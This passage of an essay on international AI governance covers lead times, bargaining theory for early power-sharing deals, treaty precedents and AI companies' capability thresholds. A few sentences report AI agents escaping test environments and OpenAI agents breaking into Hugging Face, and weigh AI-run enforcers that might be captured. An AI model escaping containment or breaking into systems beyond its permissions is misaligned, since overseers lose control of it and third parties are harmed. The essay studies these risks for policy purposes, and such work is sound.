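A country with a seven-month lead would use it up in seven months if it stopped completely, with *s* at zero, and in fourteen if it worked at half speed. To keep some lead through a three-year second stage, it would have to slow by less than a fifth, and a country twelve months ahead by less than a third. An American company three months ahead of its nearest competitor would use up half its lead by stopping completely for six weeks.

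The formula assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's. If Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, an American pause would slow them too, and the lead would last longer. Theft from American companies would shorten it. The estimates mostly compare released models, but the leading American companies keep stronger ones in-house.

A large advantage in computing power might make the leading country more willing to wait, since it could hope to regain any ground it lost. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This estimate doesn't compare the two countries' total capacity. If Kaplan is right that better algorithms now drive most progress, and that leading models need less computing power than outsiders thought, China's shortage of chips may matter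 less for training a competitive model than for running experiments and serving users. American leaders who accepted that would be less confident that they could pause and then catch up.

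## Bargaining theory: agreeing terms before anyone knows who will lead

Uncertainty about who will lead in AI makes governments reluctant to pause, but some bargains are possible only while that uncertainty lasts. A pre-negotiated settlement would set the terms for the period after advanced AI arrives while the leader is still unknown. Bargaining theory gives good reasons to sign early, but much weaker reasons to expect the eventual leader to comply.

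### Insurance against losing the race

A homeowner has to buy fire insurance before the fire, because nobody will sell it afterwards. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this comparison to develop the earlier paper's case for sharing power behind a veil of ignorance, with the United States and China as the main parties. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.)

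In Moorhouse's example, two countries each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both think they are equally likely to win. If they agree to share equally, each gets 5,000.

The gamble also averages about 5,000 units, so the deal is worth having only if governments dislike risk. Moorhouse assumes that they value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0. An even chance of each has an average value of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. Each government would therefore accept any guarantee above 100 units, and the equal split gives each of them 5,000.

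When the odds are uneven, let *p* be the US chance of winning. The smallest guarantee that each side would accept is then:

United States: 10^(4*p*)

China: 10^(4(1 − *p*))

The United States will accept 5,000 units as long as 4*p* is no greater than the logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.7, so *p* can be at most 0.925. The same calculation for China requires *p* to be at least 0.075. Both countries will therefore accept an equal split only if the US chance is between about 8% and 92%.

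The surplus from the deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its minimum. The last column of the table shows what the United States would get if the two governments always split that surplus equally.

| US chance of winning | US minimum | Chinese minimum | Surplus | US total with surplus shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | 5,789 |
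| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | 6,989 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 | 8,154 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | 9,560 |

Some deal exists at any odds short of certainty, but it becomes very lopsided as one side becomes much more likely to lead. If the United States had a 99% chance of leading, it would insist on about 91% of everything, and China would settle for 0.01%.

The wide range of odds over which an equal split is acceptable depends on using logarithmic utility, which weighs losing very heavily. With square-root utility, which Moorhouse uses in a simpler example, the even gamble is worth about 2,550 units, and both sides would accept an equal split only if each had between about a 30% and a 70% chance of winning. A government that cared only about its average winnings would gain nothing by sharing.

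The example also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no split could satisfy both. If the United States were as far ahead of China as Trump has said, it would have little need for insurance.

Moorhouse also describes early deals, mostly between individuals, whose payments depend on how large future resources turn out to be. Suppose Annie and Bob each have an even chance of receiving 100 units or 10. Annie cares only about the average, so she values this at 55, while Bob dislikes risk and values it at about 32. If Bob pays her 30 when resources are plentiful and she pays him 8 when they are scarce, she values her position at 66 and he values his at about 35. People could even make such deals about which moral theory turns out to be right, judged by an AI model they both trust. These deals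 could spread influence more widely, but they would do little to settle who governs the technology.

### What waiting costs

Both governments' best estimate of next year's odds is today's odds, because they would already have counted any good news they expected for either side. But the surplus from a deal falls faster when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move closer. The surplus therefore shrinks over time on average, which is why Moorhouse thinks both sides should want the earliest possible deal.

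Suppose the US chance is 80% today and is equally likely to be 70% or 90% in a year. The surplus is 8,409 units today and will average about 7,685 next year. If the United States and China always split the surplus equally, the United States gets 5,789 units by signing now. If it waits, it gets either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values at about 6,090, so the leader has a reason to stall. China gets 4,211 units by signing now and values waiting at only about 3,760.

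Moorhouse answers that China can compensate the leader for signing. An offer of 6,150 units today would leave both better off than waiting. But the gain is small, because the combined value of waiting is about 9,850 units out of 10,000. If the two governments are sure to reach a deal next year, they lose only 1.5% of the total by delaying. The stronger reason to hurry is that they may not reach a deal before somebody wins.

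### Renegotiating after power has shifted

A temporary deal appeals to governments that do not yet understand what they are dividing. They could, for example, settle the use of resources for twenty years and promise to renegotiate near the end. Moorhouse sees two problems with this. The new terms will reflect the balance of power at that time, so the deal loses much of its value as insurance. And if both sides know the deal is about to expire, they may race for the stronger position, and the deal may unravel early.

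The table illustrates the size of the first problem. If the two governments sign a temporary equal split at even odds, and the US chance has risen to 95% when the split expires, China's share of the new deal is 1,846 units instead of 5,000. The second problem should be mild early on and strain the first stage most once one country has pulled clearly ahead. Moving the odds from 50% to 80% gains the United States only 789 units in the next round, but moving them from 90% to 95% gains it nearly 1,200.

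### When a shift in power defeats a bargain

Political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem and have studied it mainly as a cause of war. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon argues that because war is destructive, there should always be some division of what is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. They may still fight because they hide their strength or resolve, or because they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain, even when each understands the other perfectly.

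Fearon's model has a rising state, whose chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and will be *p*₂ from the next period onward. It would like to promise that it will not use its future strength to demand more, but nobody can hold it to that. The declining state does better by attacking at once if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where δ is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one, and *c* is its cost of war. Roughly, it attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power and war is cheap enough. It need not fear that the rival will attack it later. It fears the peace it would have to accept.

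In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans in exchange for safety from a preventive attack, but once it was stronger, it would have had a strong incentive to press its advantage. Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

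Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism can explain coups, long civil wars and surprise attacks. Two parties divide a flow of benefits whose total present value is *B*. Each can use force to secure some amount, *M*₁ for the rising party and *M*₂ for the declining one, though force destroys part of the total. The rising party can never credibly promise to live on less than it could take by force later. If that leaves too little to buy off the declining party now, bargaining fails. This happens when

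δ*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

The left side is the shift in power over one period, and the right side is the surplus from not fighting.

An example shows why speed matters. Suppose two countries are equally strong, war would destroy a tenth of everything in dispute, and each country values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. The total is then worth 20 years of benefits, and either country can expect 9 by fighting now. If one country's chance of winning will jump to 80% within a year, the most it can credibly offer the other is worth about 6.3 years of benefits, so the other does better to fight. If that chance instead rises steadily to 80% over ten years, the rising country can hand over most of the benefits in the meantime. Its best credible offer is then worth about 10.9 years of benefits, more than the 9 the other country can expect from fighting,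 so a bargain can hold.

For very patient governments, Powell's condition simplifies. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, bargaining fails when the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). The threshold is 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth, and 33 points if it destroys a quarter. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. So the theory does not predict that nuclear powers will fight over AI, since a nuclear war would probably destroy more than either could hope to save by fighting.

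But a government could also do something less destructive than going to war, such as sabotaging a rival's data centres, or abandoning an agreement and developing AI as fast as possible. If that wasted only 5% of what was at stake, a shift of just over five percentage points would be enough to defeat the bargain. A first stage seems more likely to end this way than in open war.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage can ignore any treaty it signed earlier, because by definition nobody can punish it, so rivals have a reason to strike before it gets that far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that they would. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless. But they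 might risk nuclear war, it adds, if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence would also not negotiate over it, and clear evidence could make them willing to negotiate and to attack at the same time.

### Ways to make an early deal hold

An early deal can be worth signing even if it might not hold. In Moorhouse's example with even odds, a government that intends to keep its word should sign as long as it sees no more than a 46% chance that the other side will cheat and leave it with 1 unit. With square-root utility, the limit is 29%. Enforcement that worked most of the time could therefore be enough, but nobody can provide that at present.

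One remedy is balanced growth, in which both countries would expand in proportion and each could retaliate if the other moved ahead. This addresses the cause of the problem, because there is little to renegotiate if power never shifts much. Moorhouse gives three requirements: each side must be able to see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future to forgo a quick gain. Cold War arms control is a partial precedent, since countries used satellites and inspectors to check compliance with limits on nuclear weapons. AI is harder to check, because satellite images can show roughly how much computing power a data centre has but not which algorithms it runs.

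The requirement that no violation be decisive may be the hardest to meet. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly usually cooperate because they can punish a cheat next time, but a gunslinger who has been shot can't retaliate. If a secret breakthrough in AI could give one country a decisive advantage, the threat of retaliation would not deter that country from cheating.

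Governments might also use AI to bind themselves to an agreement. Each could authorize an AI system to respond to violations in proportion to their seriousness, or to damage its own side if that side broke the terms. A milder option is an AI that refuses to help its own government overpower other countries. Nobody has tested any of these arrangements between states. The other side would have to verify that the system worked as described and that its owner could not retrain it, which is at least as hard as verifying how capable it is.

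A third possibility is for the rivals to build the enforcer together. Moorhouse imagines an impartial military force run by jointly designed AI systems that follow the treaty rather than anyone's orders. Whoever captured such a force would rule everyone else, but he thinks AI could make capture less likely than it would be with human commanders. This is also untested, and after a year in which AI agents repeatedly escaped their test environments, governments would have good reason not to let them control a military force.

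In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If it stayed ahead of everyone else, neither government would gain a lead that it could use against the other. The European Union shows that former enemies can merge important functions, but its members did so over decades and began with areas such as trade. A joint laboratory would also have to outpace any secret national project.

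Short fixed terms are the only one of these remedies that governments already use routinely. They limit the damage from a bad deal, but they bring back the problem of renegotiating after power has shifted. They would work best with balanced growth, because neither side would then gain much by waiting for the terms to expire.

Fearon mentions an older remedy. In the European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains, so that they had less reason to attack it. A country that pulled ahead in AI could similarly give its rivals chips or access to its models. Doing so would shrink its lead and might make dangerous systems more widely available.

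*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage over its rivals. If rivals are confident that it will gain and abuse such an advantage, reassuring them looks difficult and may need technical breakthroughs. If they are unsure, smaller measures may be enough to keep them from starting a war. Commitments are therefore easier to arrange early, while rivals are still unsure. Moorhouse is unsure whether a power-sharing deal could be enforced but is more hopeful than not. The record supports less optimism, because nobody has tried the remedies that look most promising in theory.

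### Binding people before they understand the stakes

The usual advice for decisions that are hard to reverse is to wait and think. People who divide future resources today may not know what those resources can do, what they will later value, or which of their moral beliefs are mistaken. Moorhouse distinguishes two kinds of regret. Someone whose house never burns down may regret buying insurance, even though the purchase was sensible. The worse kind comes from learning that the reasoning was bad from the start. Societies stop children from signing long employment contracts because they expect this second kind.

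Post-Soviet Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Early deals about AI could have the same result if only the well-connected understood what they were buying.

Moorhouse suggests several safeguards. Parties might have to pass a test of understanding before they sign. A court or a trusted future AI model could void deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. A cap could limit how much anyone can commit, for example to 10% of their eventual claim. Rules could also restrict some uses of the resources, such as building weapons.

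These guardrails suit individuals better than governments. Nobody is in a position to test whether the United States or China understands a treaty. A clause that voids the agreement if a party was mistaken is more useful, but the side that turns out to be stronger will be tempted to claim it was mistaken, so the clause's value depends heavily on who judges that claim.

A cap on the winner's share looks the most promising, because a small guarantee for the loser provides much of the benefit. Suppose the two governments in the example promise the loser a tenth of the total and leave the rest to the winner. At even odds, each then has an equal chance of getting 9,000 or 1,000 units. That gamble is worth as much to it as a certain 3,000, compared with 100 without a deal. Both would accept this until one side's chance of winning passed about 98%. The winner would also have less reason to cheat,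 since it would gain 1,000 units instead of 5,000. Governments could agree on a minimum of this kind in the first stage and negotiate everything else in the second, though most of what remained would probably go to whoever was stronger by then.

Some readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), an online summary of Moorhouse's paper, would change the content of the deal. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser future people to apply them fairly. The commenter OscarD worries that two rival powers spreading into space might threaten or fight each other, and would prefer a single superintelligence that gave weight to both countries' values. Michael Dickens thinks that if the two governments can cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe.

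Cotton-Barratt's idea resembles South Africa's 34 principles, but those had a court to enforce them. Without one, the stronger country would decide what the principles meant. Dickens's proposal doesn't require anyone to know what future resources are worth, and it would prevent the shift in power that makes the other deals fragile. But it needs equally strict verification and leaves open who gets what if the ban ever ends.

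A LessWrong commenter on the same post, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, questions whether these deals have to come early. Some future decision-makers might choose to compensate the losers afterwards, honouring the insurance that everyone would have bought. The commenter concedes that this isn't guaranteed. It would require a winner that wanted to be generous, and a government afraid of losing would be unlikely to rely on that.

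### Legal tools for agreements that outlive their circumstances

Lawyers have long had to write contracts for conditions they could not predict. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, sets out which of their tools might help an agreement survive the arrival of advanced AI. He separates three kinds of ignorance. People tossing a coin know the possible results but not which will occur. People rolling a die hidden in a bag may not know how many sides it has, so they cannot list the possible results. And someone who knows they are going to Uzbekistan may still find it unfamiliar. A contract can deal with the first kind by specifying what happens in each case. The other two are harder, and for these O'Keefe proposes that the parties agree now to be bound by certain later decisions, within limits set in advance.

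The simplest tool is an option, which keeps an offer open so that one party can decide once it knows more. For example, a treaty could give each country the right to buy access to the other's best models at a fixed price. But the treaty would have to define the offer at the start, and a price set in 2026 for "access" to a "model" might mean little a few years later.

Another tool is the rule that a drastic change of circumstances can release a party from its promise. In treaty law, the change must undermine an essential basis of the agreement and radically transform what the parties still have to do. O'Keefe cites a legal scholar's finding that no state has ever won a court case with this argument. The rule may fit AI especially badly, because it covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and they would sign a treaty about advanced AI because they foresaw such a change. Drafters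 would do better to write their own release clause.

Standards such as "best efforts" or "equitable" let an agreement adapt because someone applies them to the facts at the time, but that person needs something to measure against. An American court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because publishing had known customs. Another refused to enforce a promise to use best efforts to agree on a new contract, because there were no criteria for judging those efforts. An AI treaty that promised "fair" shares would have the same problem unless it named a measure such as computing power or income.

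O'Keefe's discussion of renegotiation is the part most relevant to two-stage settlements. Parties who are required to negotiate can still fail to agree, so their bargaining power depends largely on what happens if talks fail. If one party has become much more powerful, the other may get worse terms than before. He suggests writing a default that restores the original balance, for instance by making the stronger party pay heavily if there is no agreement. That would remove much of the reward for stalling. A court can collect the payment if the parties are companies, but if they are states, one of which may have a decisive advantage, the stronger party would have to give up control of the money or equipment before the talks began.

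The last tool is to let a third party decide. Expert determination suits technical questions, and large construction projects often appoint a standing board to settle disputes as they arise. Arbitration is slower and more formal, but national courts enforce its awards under an international convention. It is better for the original contract to name a body that will choose the expert than to name the expert, who may die or acquire a conflict of interest before a dispute arises. The same caution applies to naming a particular AI model as arbiter.

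South Africa's interim constitution combined several of these tools, with principles as standards, a deadline with fallbacks, and a court. Rival governments could copy most of that. They could save time in a second stage by agreeing beforehand on what starts a renegotiation, who interprets the terms, and what happens if talks fail.

Negotiators could not specify in advance which resources will matter most. A treaty that balanced computing power would not cover an advance from better algorithms, and one that divided today's sources of wealth might leave out the most valuable new ones. They also could not know who the parties will be. A company might end up with more power than its government, or people might come to think that AI systems have claims of their own.

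## Treaty practice: agreements prepared before the event that triggers them

Governments that refuse to limit AI today might still agree on what to do if it suddenly becomes much more dangerous. They could settle the terms now and attach a trigger, a condition that brings an agreed measure into effect once it is met. Most of the first stage would then be over before the warning came. Past treaties suggest that this can work for modest measures but saves much less time on questions the parties have not already settled.

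### A one-month convention

William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, sketched an agreement to be prepared before the event that triggers it in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which Forethought published in January 2026. He calls the piece a work in progress and doesn't plan to develop it further.

The plan first defines a threshold that marks the beginning of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, using benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The threshold should come before AI could plausibly seize control, and before any country is so far ahead that it can ignore its rivals' threats. It should also come late enough for politicians to see what is happening and for AI to be useful in the negotiations.

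The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel declared the threshold crossed. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on issues including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal AI models. The United States would probably still have the final say, which MacAskill accepts because he thinks a more equal plan would be much less feasible.

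The pause is a very short first stage, and the treaties are the second. The month would cover only drafting the treaties, which countries would still have to approve. MacAskill suggests extending the convention if a month is too short.

He sees several advantages in a fixed threshold. It turns a gradual process into an event that politicians and the public can respond to, and it gives researchers a reason to prepare proposals. Losing a month also does the leader little harm if its lead is much longer, as the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models suggests.

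MacAskill gives several answers to the objection that a country about to win has no reason to stop. Pausing would make theft, supply cut-offs and pre-emptive attacks less likely, and leaders may fear that an intelligence explosion could unseat them too. Machine learning researchers could add pressure by agreeing to stop work if the government broke its promise. His answers on enforcement are weaker. He suggests that the United States might keep to the treaties voluntarily, or that the treaties could move further development into an international project. The first option relies on goodwill, and the second would require the leading country to give up its advantage within weeks.

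Another objection is that the League of Nations and the United Nations both turned out weak. MacAskill points to narrower treaties that did better, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. These are good evidence that rivals can make useful treaties, but negotiators spent more than a decade on the first and over seven years on the second, so they are poor evidence that rivals can do so in a month.

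MacAskill thinks the plan suits a takeoff lasting several months or a few years, which is what he expects. If the takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the explosion would be well advanced before delegates arrived, and if it were very slow, ordinary politics could be enough. For fast takeoffs, he suggests agreeing on the terms beforehand so that the pause starts as soon as AI crosses the threshold. That would protect the first stage, but delegates would still have to negotiate the same treaties.

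He thinks the best alternative is to regulate all these matters now, which would mean giving up the help of better AI and a clearer view of what is coming. He adds that a planned convention would encourage early drafting anyway, since drafters of a new constitution often do most of their work before the convention meets.

### The 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only after Sweden detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to warn others of a nuclear accident and the other on helping a country that has had one.

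The experts who wrote the two conventions drew on earlier work. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces that work to a 1963 agreement between the IAEA and four Nordic countries. The agency circulated model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967, and published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. After Chernobyl, its staff prepared working drafts of both conventions, and Australia's expert called these drafts invaluable.

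Drafting therefore took less than four weeks. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus. The notification convention came into force on 27 October, six months after the accident, and the assistance convention in February 1987. Each needed the consent of only three countries to take effect. According to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986), some governments declared when they signed that they would apply the conventions provisionally before they came into force.

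Governments needed political will as well as a prepared text. The American expert recalled that the United States had proposed conventions on these subjects in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready to adopt them until after Chernobyl. The accident created the political will, and because of the earlier work, governments could act before it faded.

The negotiators also moved quickly because they left out the hardest questions. Most delegations wanted countries to report every accident that could affect their neighbours, including accidents with nuclear weapons. The United States opposed this until the day before the meeting ended, then accepted a clause that allows but does not require countries to report such accidents. The conventions also said little about who pays for the damage. Luxembourg's expert thought this omission would probably keep the country from signing the assistance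 convention.

The trigger for notification stayed vague. A country must notify others of a release that crosses a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The experts never defined that phrase, and the country that has the accident makes the first judgement. Italy's expert refused to accept this. The Dutch expert wanted the text to say that an accident always counted if it was serious enough to set off a country's own large-scale emergency response. Neighbours could have observed such a response, but the final text does not include this provision.

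This weakness was visible in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that researchers traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was responsible, and no country reported an accident. Russia may have had no duty to report anything, since the amounts over Europe were harmless, but the case shows that a trigger is easy to miss when it depends on a report from a party with something to hide.

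These conventions are an encouraging sign that agreements can be drafted quickly, but they required very little of the countries that joined them. A country that reports an accident suffers some embarrassment, but it doesn't give up a lead in a technology that could decide who holds power.

### The United Nations Charter

The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945, and fifty countries signed the United Nations Charter two months later. MacAskill uses the founding of the UN as his main historical analogy. He thinks the UN came close to being a meaningful global government, and says the United States wrote almost all of the Charter.

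The two months came at the end of a twenty-month process that produced the signed Charter. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China first publicly promised to set up such an organisation in October 1943. Their officials drafted its structure at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944. They could not agree on how the Security Council should vote, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled that at Yalta in February 1945.

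Delegates in San Francisco expanded the draft's sections on colonies and on economic and social work, and added a right of self-defence, among other changes. But when smaller countries objected to the great powers' veto, the great powers made clear that there would be no organisation without it. The conference could finish quickly because the strongest countries had already agreed among themselves and would not reopen the main bargain. An AI convention could move as fast if the United States and China arrived with a joint text, but the comparison with San Francisco would not hold if they had to negotiate that text during the month.

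The Charter also shows how quickly technology can overtake a finished agreement. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, three weeks after the signing and three months before the Charter came into force. Most of the delegates had not known about the bomb. John Foster Dulles, who had advised the American delegation, later said the bomb had made the Charter obsolete before it took effect. The UN set up a commission in January 1946 to bring atomic energy under international control, but by then the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was building one, and the talks failed.

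The UN Charter provided for something like a second stage. Countries unhappy with the veto won a clause that put a proposal for a review conference on the agenda after ten years. In 1955 the members agreed in principle to hold one at an appropriate time, but they never have.

### Vienna and Montreal

The ozone treaties are the best example of a second stage that came quickly and worked. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and to protect the ozone layer, but accepted no limits on the chemicals that damage it. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set those limits, starting with a commitment to halve the production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century.

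Negotiators had tried to agree on limits before the Vienna convention. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most aerosol sprays, which some of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its own producers little. Both sides signed the convention without limits and asked the UN's environment programme to resume talks on a protocol, with a conference planned for 1987. The second stage therefore began with a conference date, competing proposals and negotiators who had been arguing about them since 1982.

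Two months after Vienna, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The finding alarmed the public, although researchers did not firmly establish that CFCs were the cause until after governments had signed the protocol. Economics mattered at least as much. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. American producers announced support for international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that their government would otherwise restrict them alone.

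Every country would suffer from a thinner ozone layer, and none stood to gain lasting power over the others by delaying. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so that they could not profit by taking over the market for ozone-depleting chemicals, and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. AI differs on most of these points. Its main benefits come from the same systems as its dangers, no company has a safe substitute ready to sell, and the country that delays longest may gain lasting power over the others.

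The protocol's most useful feature for AI may be its procedure for changing the limits. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and the parties can then tighten the limits by a qualified majority vote. The change binds every party without another round of ratification. Governments agreed to this in advance, but only for chemicals the protocol already covers. In 1990 the parties used the procedure to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000.

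The table shows how long each agreement took, measured from a convenient starting point. Even for the Montreal Protocol, almost four years passed between the signing of the Vienna Convention and the day the limits took legal effect. That is longer than the typical gap between an interim constitution and a final one.

| Agreement | Starting point | Months to an agreed text | Further months to entry into force |
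|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | Chernobyl | 5 | 1 |
| Nuclear accident assistance | Chernobyl | 5 | 5 |
| UN Charter | San Francisco conference opens | 2 | 4 |
| Montreal Protocol | Vienna Convention signed | 30 | 15 |

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a trigger for restoring sanctions, and three governments used it ten years later. Iran accepted tight controls on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231. Russia or China could veto any new sanctions, so the Western governments wanted a way to restore the old ones if Iran broke the deal.

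The drafters kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions by having the Council vote on whether to keep them lifted. Under paragraph 11, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it considered significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If that resolution failed, including by veto, all the old sanctions returned. Lawyers and diplomats call this "snapback".

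The United States tried to use this procedure to reimpose UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, two years after President Trump had left the nuclear deal, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members replied that the US notification was invalid, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. The Council took no action and the sanctions stayed off, so the automatic procedure still depended on members agreeing on who could start it.

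France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still participants, and they sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. According to Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025), the three had offered to extend the deadline for using snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors do their work and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium, but they judged that Iran had not engaged seriously. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also won four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). In a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office, the three governments welcomed the return of six earlier resolutions at 8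 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

The mechanism thus ran on schedule even though two permanent members opposed it. But a Russian diplomat told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia and China argued that the three governments had no standing to act, and that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions expired on 18 October 2025 as originally planned.

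This dispute has severely hampered the parts of the system that need continuing cooperation. The returning resolutions revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report violations. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Council could not agree on a chair for the committee, and in April Russia and China rejected the candidates for the panel. In September they vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate by a year, although eleven members voted for it. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) notes that the sanctions remain in effect without the experts and that Western governments may set up their own monitoring team. An American analyst told RFE/RL in 2025 that he would judge snapback by whether its supporters could recreate the panel, a test it has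 so far failed.

The trigger also did not bring Iran back into compliance. Iran responded by saying it would suspend a new arrangement with the IAEA, and inspectors have been unable to verify its stock of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Those attacks came before snapback and probably did more to end inspections than snapback did. Still, a trigger of this kind can restore a legal penalty on schedule without changing the penalised country's behaviour.

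The three governments would have lost the right to use snapback in October, so they had to use it or give it up while talks were still possible. An AI agreement whose trigger expired on a set date would put the same pressure on its members, perhaps before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

### AI companies' thresholds

AI companies have already adopted triggers for themselves through if-then commitments. In these, a company promises to apply particular safeguards to a model, or hold it back, if the model shows a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds of this kind.

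Anthropic activated a higher level of safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but said it could no longer rule this out. The threshold concerned help for people with basic scientific training who wanted to make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. Both companies released the models with extra filters, monitoring and security.

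One sensible trigger applies the safeguards unless the company can show that the model is safe enough. Proving that a model is dangerous can take months of testing, and a company that waits for proof may act too late. With this trigger, slow or ambiguous tests lead to more caution instead of less.

The companies also decided for themselves when they had crossed a threshold. At Anthropic the chief executive and a designated officer decided, and at OpenAI company leaders decided with advice from an internal safety group. Outside testers contributed evidence but could not declare that a threshold had been crossed. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that its hacking tests supported OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra is nonetheless publicly available, so even the highest rating does not prevent a model's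 release.

The companies have repeatedly changed their rules close to when they would apply. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so that it no longer covered some employees who might steal the model. In April 2025, three months before its first "High" rating for a released product, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. OpenAI announced another rewrite of its rules in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

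Some of these changes may have been improvements, since the early policies were guesses about systems that did not yet exist. But a trigger constrains a company very little if the company can change it a week before it would apply. Governments under competitive pressure would also have a motive to change their triggers, but a treaty would at least make them ask the other parties first. Thresholds that lead to extra safeguards have a better record than thresholds that require a company to stop. Companies accepted the burden of extra safeguards several times, but weakened their promises to stop before those promises could burden them much.

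### Who declares the trigger

An ideal condition would track the real danger and be easy to verify. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that these two aims usually conflict. Finke discusses conditions for loosening an agreement, but the same problem arises for conditions that start one.

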